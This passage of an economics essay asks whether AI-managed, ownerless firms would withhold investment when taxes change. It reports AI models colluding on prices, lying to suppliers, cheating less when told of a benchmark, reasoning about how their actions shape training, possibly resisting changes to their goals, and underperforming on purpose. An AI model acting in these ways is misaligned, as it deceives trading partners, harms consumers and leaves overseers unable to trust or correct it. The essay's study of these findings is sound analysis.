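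The result depends on members being willing to push out their colleagues. Ellerman (2018), in *On some alleged 'problems' and alleged 'solutions' in the labor-managed firm literature*, shows that a conventional corporation could behave just as perversely if a controlling group could manipulate membership to its own advantage. The *Harvard Business Review* discussed a version of the problem as early as 1927. The problem therefore comes from the power to exclude people who share in the profits, whether or not workers are in charge.

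Real worker-owned firms can also respond to prices more simply, by changing pay. Ben Craig and John Pencavel studied plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest and found that worker-owned mills tended to adjust pay, while conventional mills adjusted employment. If a mill can raise pay in good years, its members can benefit from a higher price without anyone losing a job.

Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich raised a different problem, that workers have less reason to want their firm to invest if they cannot sell their stake and lose it when they leave. Workers close to retirement would rather take this year's profit as pay than spend it on a machine that will mostly benefit their successors. A shareholder who leaves a company can still benefit from such a machine, because the price of the shares reflects what it will earn in future.

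Suppose each member of the battery factory can earn 7 percent a year on personal savings, and the factory is considering a machine that never wears out. A shareholder would accept a return of 7 percent because the share can be sold later. A worker who leaves in ten years gets the yearly income but never the original money back, so the machine has to earn 14.2 percent. For a worker who leaves in five years, it has to earn 24.4 percent. *Why has labor managed firm failed* cites Furubotn's argument that members probably plan over an even shorter period than the time they expect to stay.

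The battery factory's second production line would return 7.5 percent after tax at the old rate. Only a worker who expected to stay for about 40 years would vote for it, so the factory would probably reject the line even if the government cancelled the planned tax rise.

The tax would still matter for better projects, though. A line that earned 20 percent before tax would return 15 percent at the old rate and 13 percent at the new one. Workers with ten years left would support investing in it before the rise, unless they knew the rise was coming soon, and would oppose it afterwards. The members therefore practise conditional withholding as a shareholder does, but they demand a higher return.

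Firms can fix much of this by giving each member an internal capital account, as *Horizon Problem and its Solution* describes. The firm credits each account with the member's share of retained profits and pays that share out later. A worker who leaves after ten years then recovers the money as well as the income from it, so 7 percent is enough again. *The Labor-Managed Firm in the Long Run* (Dow 2018) also treats the problem as arising only under certain conditions.

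Underinvestment seems less common than the theory suggests. Fathi Fakhfakh, Virginie Pérotin and Mónica Gago compared French worker cooperatives with conventional firms and did not find that the cooperatives were generally short of capital. French law requires cooperatives to put part of each year's profit into a reserve that members can't divide among themselves, so members can't vote to take all the profit as pay.

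These two remedies have different consequences for a government. A capital account makes a worker care about returns much as a shareholder does, so the worker partly becomes an investing owner. A compulsory reserve keeps money in the firm whatever the members expect, which makes the cooperative more like the ownerless firm.

### How the four compare

| Producer | What investment responds to | Response to announced policies | Pressure on the government |
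|---|---|---|---|
| State enterprises | Approval and funding from the ministry | Bargaining for exemptions, with little change in investment | Demands for more investment, and public anger over shortages |
| Nonprofit hospitals | Available cash and credit | Possible, if managers build up reserves, but the evidence is thin | Loss of unprofitable services, and lawsuits over funding cuts |
| Foundation-owned companies | Retained earnings and long-term prospects, and sometimes outside shareholders | Probably weak, because foundations are patient | Possible moves abroad, and warnings from business leaders |
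| Worker-managed firms | Returns during the years members expect to stay | Likely, because members want to protect their own income | Low investment, which a small tax cut may not revive |

Producers respond most to returns where people can still take profits for themselves, as workers can, and least where the state covers losses. The hospitals fall in between because they have to cover their own costs but nobody takes the profits. An ownerless AI firm would probably behave like the hospitals if the government let it fail, and like the state enterprises if the government covered its losses.

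None of the governments faced quite the situation that AI-run production could create. American nonprofits produced only about 5.5 percent of the country's output in 2010, so the government could rely on companies with owners for most of the rest. The hospitals also borrowed from private lenders, as the ownerless battery factory might. Socialist state enterprises produced most of their countries' output, but the state largely controlled prices. Yugoslavia came closer because its firms had no private owners and sold in markets, but workers had a claim on their firms' current income and the state softened firms' budget constraints.

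All of these organisations also had human managers. Kornai's directors wanted bigger factories partly because size brought them status. Hospital executives have careers to protect, although Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) find that their pay and job security depend less on performance at nonprofits than at for-profits. The workers in Furubotn and Pejovich's argument ignore distant returns because they will retire or change jobs. An AI manager needn't want status or ever retire, so investment hunger and short horizons might disappear, or might arise for different reasons. The findings about cash should apply better to AI-run producers, because a hospital can't build a new wing it can't pay for, whoever manages it.

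## Whether an AI manager's target makes it withhold

An AI manager has no career or pension to protect, but it does work towards a target, which may be a goal somebody gave it or one it acquired in training. If a tax rise makes a new factory less useful for reaching that target, the manager might cancel the factory much as a shareholder would. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI manager pursues a target.
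2. A policy changes which investments serve the target.
3. The manager foresees this.
4. It therefore invests less where policy is unfavourable.

Conditional withholding doesn't require anyone to have a right to the profits, so an ownerless firm could do it too. Whether a tax changes which investments an AI manager prefers depends on its target, while its abilities determine whether it pursues that target consistently and foresees a policy's effects.

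### Whether AI systems respond to costs

Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents already adjust when something hinders their goals, so courts could influence them with fines. An agent that finds its tools slow on an old computer will move the work to the cloud. A capable agent should likewise avoid a fine if paying it would set back its goal. The agent doesn't have to respect the law or be conscious to respond this way. Arbel and colleagues point out that even E. coli bacteria change direction when the nutrients and toxins around them change.

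They also think fines would influence an AI whatever its goal, because pursuing any goal takes resources. An AI needs computing power to run at all, and with more of it, the AI can run more copies of itself and reason for longer.

A firm can avoid a fine by taking more care, but it can avoid a profit tax only by earning less or by earning the money elsewhere. At a tax rate of 35 percent, an AI manager that wants resources still keeps €0.65 of each extra euro of profit, so it has a reason to keep investing unless it has a better use for the money.

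An AI manager may also respond weakly or erratically to costs. Arbel and colleagues accept that today's agents adapt imperfectly, but they expect developers to improve them because capable agents are profitable. They also expect companies whose AI managers waste resources to run out of money and disappear.

Competition would take a long time to remove managers that ignored tax rates when choosing where to build. Suppose two ownerless firms start at the same size. One always builds at home and grows by 6 percent a year, while the other builds in a country with lower taxes and grows by 8 percent. After 20 years the second firm would have 59 percent of their combined capital, and after 50 years it would have 72 percent. A government could therefore keep getting investment from managers like the first firm's for decades.

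Officials might also struggle to work out what an AI manager is trying to achieve. According to Arbel and colleagues, an AI agent's goals come from its training data, the behaviour its developers rewarded, its instructions and its circumstances. These often conflict, and no human knows exactly what goals result. A finance ministry can usually assume that shareholders want a good return. If it had to guess what AI managers wanted, it might give up a tax that would have done no harm, or impose one that stopped investment.

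### One tax rise under four targets

Suppose the battery factory already has the €100 million in cash that its second production line would cost. As before, raising the profit tax from 25 to 35 percent lowers the line's after-tax return from 7.5 to 6.5 percent, and money invested abroad returns 7 percent. The illustrative calculations below vary only the manager's target.

If the target is payouts to an owner who can invest abroad, the manager cancels the line and pays the owner the €100 million. It withholds investment as the shareholder did, because it makes the same comparison on the shareholder's behalf.

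Whether the tax rise changes the manager's decision depends on how its target is worded. Suppose the target is to maximise total payouts over a set number of years, counting a euro next year the same as a euro today. The manager compares €100 million now with the line's profits over the whole period. The line earns back its cost in 13.3 years at the old tax rate and 15.4 years at the new one. A manager with a ten-year target wouldn't build the line at either rate, and one with a twenty-year target would build it at both. The tax rise changes the decision only if the target covers between 13.3 and 15.4 years.

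A manager whose target is to grow the firm's assets would build the line at either tax rate if the only alternative were to leave the cash idle. It would build abroad if it could, as in the earlier calculations, but it might also stay in the country and switch to another industry. If the higher rate applied only to battery makers and a warehouse returned 7 percent after tax, the manager would build the warehouse, and the government would keep the investment but not get the extra batteries.

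Now suppose the target is a fixed quantity of a million batteries a year. If the existing line can make that many, the manager has no reason to build a second one, even if the government abolishes the tax. If it needs the second line, it builds it at either tax rate as soon as it has the money.

The tax can still delay this manager if it starts with no cash. A factory that had to save the €100 million from a yearly profit of €20 million would need 6.7 years at the old tax rate and 7.7 years at the new one. A tax cut would shorten that time. A promise to cut the tax later might calm the speculators in Block's scenario, but it would not help a manager short of cash buy machines sooner unless a bank would lend against the promise.

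The fourth target is a public mission, such as storing enough electricity to prevent winter power cuts in the country. This manager has no reason to move abroad or pay money out, so it builds the line at either rate for as long as it can afford to. But it might respond to how the government spends the tax. The higher rate takes another €1 million a year from the line, and the mission loses nothing if the government spends that on storing electricity. If the government instead spends it on something that makes power cuts more likely, the manager has a reason to keep its taxable profits low, perhaps by selling batteries to the grid at cost. The country would then get its batteries but little revenue from them.

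Other policies could make the mission-driven manager withhold investment. If the government banned these batteries from the grid, the manager would cancel the second line because it would no longer serve the mission. The manager might build it if the government lifted the ban.

| Target | If the firm can build only at home | If it can also build abroad | What would bring the line back |
|---|---|---|---|
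| Payouts to an owner | Cancels the line and pays out the cash | Cancels the line | A tax rate below 30 percent |
| Growth of the firm's assets | Builds the line | Builds abroad instead | A tax rate below 30 percent |
| A fixed quantity of batteries | Builds the line if it needs it | Builds wherever it can reach the quantity soonest | More cash, or a higher quantity |
| A public mission at home | Builds the line | Builds the line at home | A change in any policy that works against the mission |

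Nearly all human investors want a return, which is why Block could speak of business confidence across a whole economy. AI managers with different targets would not all react to the same tax. They would react together if most of them had the same target, and the AI-run businesses researchers have studied most closely were all meant to make money.

### AI managers in practice

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, uses a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. An AI model receives $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the simulation ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of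 business.

The best models do well at this. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428 over six runs in September 2026. Only GPT-6 Astra had done better, at $15,515. Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the leading models get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. They can therefore respond to a supplier that charges too much, which takes some of the same skills as responding to a tax.

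The simulation also illustrates how the wording of a target can discourage investment without any change in policy. The model's instructions state that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, and that unrealised profits do not. A can of cola still in the machine on the last day therefore adds nothing to the score. A manager that followed these instructions closely would have the same short horizon as a worker close to retirement, and would stop restocking shortly before the year ended, however well the machine was selling.

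Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, far behind the leading models, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper that describes it. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It also placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. If suspicion caused the small orders, the model was acting like a business that invests less when it loses confidence in its surroundings. But it also bargained weakly, so it may just have been bad at the job.

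AI managers have had more trouble running real businesses. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to Anthropic's account of the first phase, a customer offered the AI $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the AI replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost all of its customers. When someone questioned this, it said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

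The first phase of Project Vend lost money, and the second went better. The project introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and additional AI roles all at once between the phases, so nobody can tell which of them helped, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. AI agents made all the business decisions, such as what to stock and how much to charge, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Newspaper reporters later persuaded one AI-run vending machine to give away everything it had, and it went bankrupt.

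Luna, the AI agent that runs the shop in San Francisco, started with $100,000, which it used to sign a lease, buy from suppliers and pay its staff, according to *World's first AI store manager*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the shop was losing money fast and had hardly any customers. Andon Labs also has an AI-run café in Stockholm. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the fees for running the AI often match or exceed the day's revenue. An ordinary investor would probably have closed both businesses by now. Andon Labs runs them as experiments, so it has reasons other than profit to pay for them.

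In August, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written a lateness policy but had forgotten it. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey (2026) adds in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that AI agents have difficulty acting unless someone prompts them directly.

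A manager like this might not notice a tax rise until a bill arrived or a person mentioned it. It would then react late, with little or no anticipation effect. This weakness may not last long, because scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen quickly. The best Grok score rose from $35 with version 4.3 to $10,537 with version 4.7.

### Learning to punish rivals

In a deliberate capital strike, investors give up some profit to put pressure on a government. AI systems have similarly learned to give up profit to put pressure on competitors that cut prices.

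The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues. They had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs had data on past prices but couldn't communicate, and they learned by trial and error which prices brought the most profit. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they usually settled on prices well above the competitive level.

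The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to roughly their old prices. Nobody had programmed this punishment, which works because a price cut brings a short gain followed by a longer loss. Suppose each seller normally earns €10 a round, and one earns €14 by undercutting its rival. If the rival's response holds both to €7 for the next two rounds, the first seller gains €4 and then loses €6. The rival also loses money, but its response protects the high price in later rounds.

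Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told pricing agents based on these models to seek long-run profit. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and their written plans mentioned the danger of starting a price war. Small changes to the wording of their instructions strongly affected the prices they set.

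AI models also make explicit deals. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it in a version of Andon Labs' simulation where several models run vending machines at the same location. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. But the models in these games could email each other, so they could agree on prices without first learning from experience to punish price cuts.

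An AI manager could in theory treat a tax rise like a rival's price cut, holding back investment at some loss to itself until the government gave way. But it would struggle to learn this by trial and error, because tax rises are rare. The typical municipality in Link and colleagues' study raised its tax less than once a decade, while Calvano's programs had hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. An AI manager would have to work out from general knowledge that the government might back down, or practise against simulated governments before taking over a real factory.

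### Experiments with taxes

No published experiment appears to have given an AI manager money to invest, changed a tax and measured its response. The claim that an AI manager's target would make it withhold investment therefore rests on reasoning and on evidence from other situations.

The closest simulations are about workers. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues simulated people who gather materials, trade and build houses, and who learn by trial and error how to do best for themselves under various tax systems. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes because this reduced their tax. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues had language models play workers who choose how much to work while another model sets the taxes. The AI systems in both simulations respond to taxes, but they decide how much to work or earn, not whether to build a factory.

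Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try their online simulation, in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation supports their general point about costs, but penalties for bad behaviour differ from taxes on investment.

Vending-Bench could provide a more direct test with a few changes. The experimenters would need to tax income the manager could choose not to earn, because a 35 percent tax on the final bank balance would still leave the largest balance the largest. They could offer a second vending machine for $1,000 on day 200, with 165 days left. If it earned $10 a day after costs, it would bring in $1,650 by the end of the year, so a manager trying to maximise its balance should buy it. With a 40 percent tax on those earnings, the manager would keep only $990 and should refuse. The experimenters could then repeal the tax and see whether the manager bought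 a machine while there was still time for it to pay off. They could also announce the tax in advance, or give some managers a fixed number of cans to sell instead of a balance to maximise.

The models might have behaved differently because they recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When the instructions also mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 percent. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The blogger calls these results very tentative. Still, a model might withhold investment in a simulated economy but not when running a real factory, or the reverse.

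### Responding to a policy and trying to change it

An AI manager may cancel a production line because a tax means the line no longer serves its target. It takes the tax rate as given, like the price of lithium. Structural dependence requires only this kind of behaviour. If the manager instead cancelled a line it would otherwise have built, in order to get the tax lowered, that would be a deliberate capital strike, and the manager would have to consider how the government will react.

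*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a limited sign of this ability. Both researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. While reading records of routine tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models. It sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced in training, making similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training.

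Developers' training decisions affect an AI model somewhat as a government's policies affect a firm. A model that changes its behavior now to influence its later training is reasoning like an investor who withholds investment to influence next year's tax. But the similarity is loose. GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only some of the time, and it appeared to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. It was also reasoning about its own training and wasn't withholding anything from anyone.

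Højmark and Newman guess that the habit came from training in which the model learned to think about how it was being graded and how to earn rewards. If they are right, AI managers trained in simulated economies might learn to think about government ministers in a similar way, at least if the simulated ministers sometimes gave in.

AI models have already lied to suppliers to try to get better terms. In one Andon Labs test run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the results as an earlier distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

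An AI manager could bluff a minister in the same way, by claiming that a neighbouring country had offered a lower tax. A minister who believed the threat might give in even if the manager's target gave it no reason to leave. This would be direct influence, like lobbying, and a government could resist it by checking the claim. Checking wouldn't help against real withholding, because the second production line would be missing whether or not anyone had made a threat.

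### Rewriting the target

Rewriting the AI manager's target could end all of this withholding. A government can't change what shareholders want, but if the battery factory's manager refused to build the second line because its target was the growth of the firm's assets, someone could tell it to make as many batteries as the country needs. In Vending-Bench 2, a few sentences of instructions set the target. If a few sentences were enough to change an AI manager's decision, a government would have no reason to give up a tax to get it to invest.

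To do this, a government would need access to the AI, the skill to change it and the legal authority to do so. The government might not have access if the factory rents its AI manager from a developer in another country. Delaware's draft law would give the company's member, not the state, the power to change the AI, and in a company with no members there might be nobody with that power.

Skill is a problem because an AI's goals don't come only from its instructions. Training also produces goals, and researchers are still at an early stage in working out how. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that discussion of how traits change still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

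Changes between two versions of Claude suggest that developers can remove one kind of behaviour and leave a related one in place. Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels in every game. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and refused each time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. It also made less money than the older model, even in runs without competitors, where refusing to collude can't explain the difference. A government that removed a manager's tendency to withhold investment might likewise get a manager that built the second line and then ran it badly.

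The AI might also resist a change to its target. Arbel and colleagues describe "goal preservation", in which an AI tries to keep its present goals because it would be less likely to achieve them if they were changed. An AI that reasons about its training, as GLM-5.3 sometimes does, could act as if it had accepted a new target and return to the old one after training. Inspectors would find this hard to notice in a model that behaves better when it detects that it is being measured.

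Legal authority may be the hardest to get. A law letting ministers set the targets of privately run factories would give them much of the power to compel investment that Lindblom thought governments in market systems lacked. Owners of other companies might fear that ministers would set their AI managers' targets next, and invest less. A government would lose little investment this way if most production were already ownerless, but otherwise the law could deter more investment than it added.

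Someone other than the government may have the access, skill and authority to change an AI manager's target. An AI developer could set the targets of thousands of factories by training their AI managers, even if it had no right to the factories' profits. Ministers who wanted the second line built would then have to persuade the developer to change the target, so they would depend on the developer instead of the AI manager.

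## Output that falls without a decision to withhold

Suppose the AI manager of the ownerless battery factory has the sole goal of making more batteries, and nobody changes that goal. It will never cancel a production line to avoid a tax. A government can still reduce the factory's output by taking money the factory would have invested, or by raising its costs until it goes out of business. A policy might also make AI systems worse at their work. In each case, output would fall without any person or AI system deciding to withhold it.

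Officials who need the batteries might give up the policy even if nobody decides to withhold output. That depends on how closely output follows the policy and on whether officials can tell that it does.

### Less money to reinvest

In January 1984, Chile's military government cut the tax on profits that companies kept in the business. Until then, a company with publicly traded shares paid 10 percent on all its profits and another 40 percent on whatever it retained from the rest, or 46 percent in total on retained profits. Other companies typically paid almost 50 percent. The reform lowered the total to 10 percent for both kinds of company, though those with traded shares didn't get the full cut until 1986.

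Hsieh and Parker (2006) report in *Taxes and Growth in a Financially Underdeveloped Country* that investment rose by 4.5 percent of GDP in the first year and by more than 10 percent of GDP within five years. Businesses' retained profits paid for the whole increase.

Hsieh and Parker explain the rise using a model of a firm that has good projects but can't borrow. The firm can invest only its after-tax profit, so each peso it saves in tax becomes a peso of investment. With a yearly profit of €20 million, the battery factory would need ten years to save for its second production line at a tax rate of 50 percent, but less than six at 10 percent.

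A firm that can borrow responds much less to a tax cut, because a shortage of cash wasn't limiting its investment. As a rough benchmark, Hsieh and Parker suppose that half of Chile's firms, weighted by their capital, couldn't borrow. The tax cut would then have raised investment by at least 4 percent of GDP, a little less than half of the actual rise.

Many Chilean firms probably had trouble borrowing, because the country's banks had been in crisis since 1982. If a shortage of cash had held investment back, investment should have risen most in industries that rely heavily on outside finance. Hsieh and Parker ranked industries by how much American companies in them rely on outside finance. They estimate that by the end of 1987, an industry one standard deviation above the average had added 6 to 13 percent more capital than one the same distance below. But the more reliant industries did not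 add more capital than the others in 1984, when total investment first jumped, so a shortage of cash may not explain that year's jump.

The evidence from individual factories is mixed. Before the reform, some factories' investment had closely followed their profits, which suggests that they depended on their own cash. During the reform, these factories raised their yearly investment by 3 to 4 percent of their capital, relative to other factories. Firms with low cash reserves may also have invested more, but small firms and firms that rented their premises did not. Hsieh and Parker argue that size is a poor guide to which firms the reform would affect in Chile, where even fairly large firms struggled to borrow and the owners of many small ones paid little tax.

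Chile had recently carried out other reforms, including privatising its pension system and opening up to trade. Hsieh and Parker think these helped the economy but came too early to explain the timing of the boom. Easier borrowing doesn't explain the boom either, because bank credit was still shrinking when investment began to rise sharply. Some of the rise may have been a recovery from the deep recession of 1982, although several of Latin America's other large economies stagnated for the rest of the decade.

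Chile's reform left high taxes on dividends in place, which gave company owners a new reason to leave profits in the firm. Some of the extra investment may have come from owners responding to a better return, whereas an ownerless firm would respond only to the extra cash. The comparison between industries suggests that cash mattered too, because owners in every industry had the same new reason to retain profits.

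Hsieh and Parker add that a tax on retained profits does serious damage only where firms have productive projects to spend the money on. If an ownerless firm had no such projects left, a government might lose little if it invested less.

### Which firms survive

Economists usually assume that firms try to make as much profit as possible. Armen Alchian thought economists could predict how an industry would respond to new conditions without this assumption. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he pointed out that managers can't know in advance which action will be the most profitable. But firms that keep losing money disappear, whatever their managers were trying to do, so the survivors can look as if they had been seeking profit all along.

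Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, the only people still moving are on that road. They were just lucky, though an observer might admire their foresight. If the petrol then moves to a different road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, and the traffic shifts although nobody has changed route. Similarly, a change in economic conditions can change which firms make up an industry without changing how any firm behaves. Economists still took this argument seriously half a century later. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a dictionary entry on the subject, opens with a passage from Alchian.

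Selection could make AI-run firms respond to policy even if none of their managers sought profit. Suppose ten AI-run factories each make 100,000 batteries a year and sell them at a world price of €100. The most efficient factory makes a battery for €90, the next for €91, and so on up to €99. Each manager tries to make as many batteries as it can, and each factory has €1 million in reserve.

The government then imposes a levy of €4.50 per battery, and four of the factories start losing money. They keep producing until their reserves run out, which takes just under three years for the worst factory and four years, almost seven years and twenty years for the others. Output eventually falls by 40 percent, although all four managers make as many batteries as they can until their reserves are gone.

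A profit tax wouldn't close any of these factories, because a factory owes it only if it makes a profit. Even at 90 percent, a factory that earned €1 on each battery would keep 10 cents. In Alchian's account, a firm needs only some profit to survive, and a shareholder would usually demand much more. A government that had to worry only about which firms survived could therefore tax profits heavily, but it would have to be careful with policies that raise costs or hold down prices. It could raise costs further if every producer in the world faced the same levy, since the price of batteries could then rise and keep more producers in business.

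A good way of running a firm spreads slowly if it spreads only through the growth of the firms that use it. Companies have always imitated successful rivals too, but they can't clone a rival's managers. An AI developer can copy a successful AI manager exactly and install the copy in another factory the same day.

Suppose two AI managers each run half of a country's factories, and neither considers tax. Because of a quirk in their training, one tends to build new factories at home and the other in a neighbouring country, where taxes happen to be lower. In the earlier example of two such firms, which grew by 6 and 8 percent a year, the faster one had only 59 percent of their combined capital after 20 years. But suppose that each year, a tenth of the firms using the first manager replace it with a copy of the second because it has grown faster. After 20 years, the second manager would run about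 94 percent of the firms. It would look to the home government as though AI managers had learned to avoid its taxes.

Somebody has to decide to install each copy, but they only need to know which manager has done better, not why. Copying can quickly change who runs the existing factories and where the next one goes, but building a factory still takes time and money.

Fast copying could also make an industry more fragile. Alchian's travellers took different roads, so some happened to choose the right one and kept moving. If nearly every battery factory used the same AI manager, a new levy that it handled badly could ruin most of them at once, leaving few differently run factories to replace them.

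None of this happens if the state rescues firms that lose money, as Hungary did with its state enterprises. Every factory would then survive the levy, and taxpayers would cover the losses.

### Worse work from AI systems

A factory with plenty of money can still lose output if its AI systems do poor work. For instance, a security flaw in the software that controls its machines could let an attacker shut it down. Some evidence suggests that the quality of an AI model's code depends on whom the code is for.

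The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested this on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant background details, such as where the customer was based. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the background, for 30,250 runs in all. Another AI model then graded the code for security. Measured against a person's separate grading of 85 answers, the AI grader identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

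DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when given no added background, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, often after planning the work in detail, while Western models almost never refused.

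In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The model built one several times, and each version had severe security flaws. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike says it doesn't know the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write bad code on purpose. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, which might then affect unrelated work. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives this idea some indirect support. It identifies a feature inside a DeepSeek-R1 model that is linked to agreement with the Chinese government. The researchers tested the feature by strengthening and weakening it while asking the model about subjects such as Tiananmen Square,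 but they were studying political answers, not code.

The wording of the instructions may also explain part of the result. *The Language of Security* (2026) finds that the grammatical parts of a prompt, and their position in it, significantly affect how often open models write insecure code. CrowdStrike's Tibet example differs from the baseline in two ways, because it adds both Tibet and an industrial control system. The most striking of the 121 versions will also tend to overstate the typical effect. The Uyghur and Falun Gong results make it less likely that wording explains the whole result.

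CrowdStrike varied who the customer was, but a government would want to know whether AI systems do worse work under policies they object to. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, come closer to testing this. They asked seven AI models to choose between two outcomes at a time, including public policies on matters such as tax and education, and used the answers to rank each model's preferences. Then they had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would supposedly fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

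Other AI models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for an outcome the model liked won 51.2 percent of the time against entries written for one it disliked, which is no better than chance. Entries written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent of the time, so the models writing them could do better work. Quality fell only when winning would fund something harmful, and those entries won 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no sponsor.

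These results suggest that an AI manager wouldn't run a factory badly just because it preferred a lower tax. It might do worse work under a policy it had been trained to see as harmful. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and writing an essay is very different from running a factory. AI models can also underperform deliberately, but that would be a form of withholding.

How a government treats AI systems might also affect their output. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), Andy Hall of Stanford University and colleagues ran 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro summarised technical documents as part of a team. In half the sessions, a manager quickly accepted the work. In the rest, the manager sent adequate work back five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's tone and whether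 workers who performed poorly risked being replaced.

After the repetitive work, the models were more likely to question whether the system they worked in was legitimate. Their answers on a seven-point scale shifted by about 2 to 5 percent. Pay and the manager's tone made little difference. In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for later copies of themselves. Copies that read notes from the repetitive sessions showed some of the same shift, even though their own work was easy.

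A government could create similar conditions if its permit office kept rejecting an AI manager's applications without giving a reason. But Hall and colleagues measured what the models said about the system, not whether they did worse work, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason to doubt that such statements lead to worse work. Hall and colleagues also accept that the models may have been playing the part of a frustrated worker, and some of the models' writing showed they knew they were in a study.

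### When a fall in output resembles investor pressure

Investors can make a government drop a policy because investment varies with the policy, officials can see the connection, and investment recovers when the policy changes. A fall in output that nobody chose would put similar pressure on a government if it met the same three conditions.

A shortage of cash meets all three conditions fairly well. In Chile, companies paid the tax on retained profits every month, so cutting it gave them more money almost immediately. Officials could see investment rise, and within about five years growing revenue from the general profits tax had more than replaced the revenue lost through the cut. The elected governments of the 1990s raised the tax on retained profits only to 15 percent. They may have had other reasons for stopping there, but a government that feared losing investment would have done the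 same.

The recovery would be incomplete, though. If a higher tax slowed an ownerless firm's growth from 8 to 6 percent a year for ten years, repealing it would restore the faster growth but leave the firm 17 percent smaller than if the tax had never risen.

Selection puts weaker pressure on officials because it takes longer. Two years after the battery levy, all ten factories would still be open, and a minister could reasonably conclude that the levy had done no harm. By the time the last factory closed, eighteen years later, few people would blame the levy. Repealing the levy after five years would save two of the factories, but someone would have to reopen or replace the two that had already failed. Rapid copying could make the connection between the levy and the closures easier to see by speeding up the change. It could also help with recovery, because a developer can restore an old AI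 manager from a saved copy, though nobody can restore a factory that way once its creditors have sold the machines.

On present evidence, poor work by AI systems would put little pressure on a government. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, China's rules on AI made some code less secure, but it took tens of thousands of tests to find this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded the experiment in its database of AI incidents, in *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), so officials could at least read about it. Even if China changed the rules, the association would remain in the model until a developer retrained it. The Chinese government might not want to change them anyway, since the worse code went to groups it disfavours.

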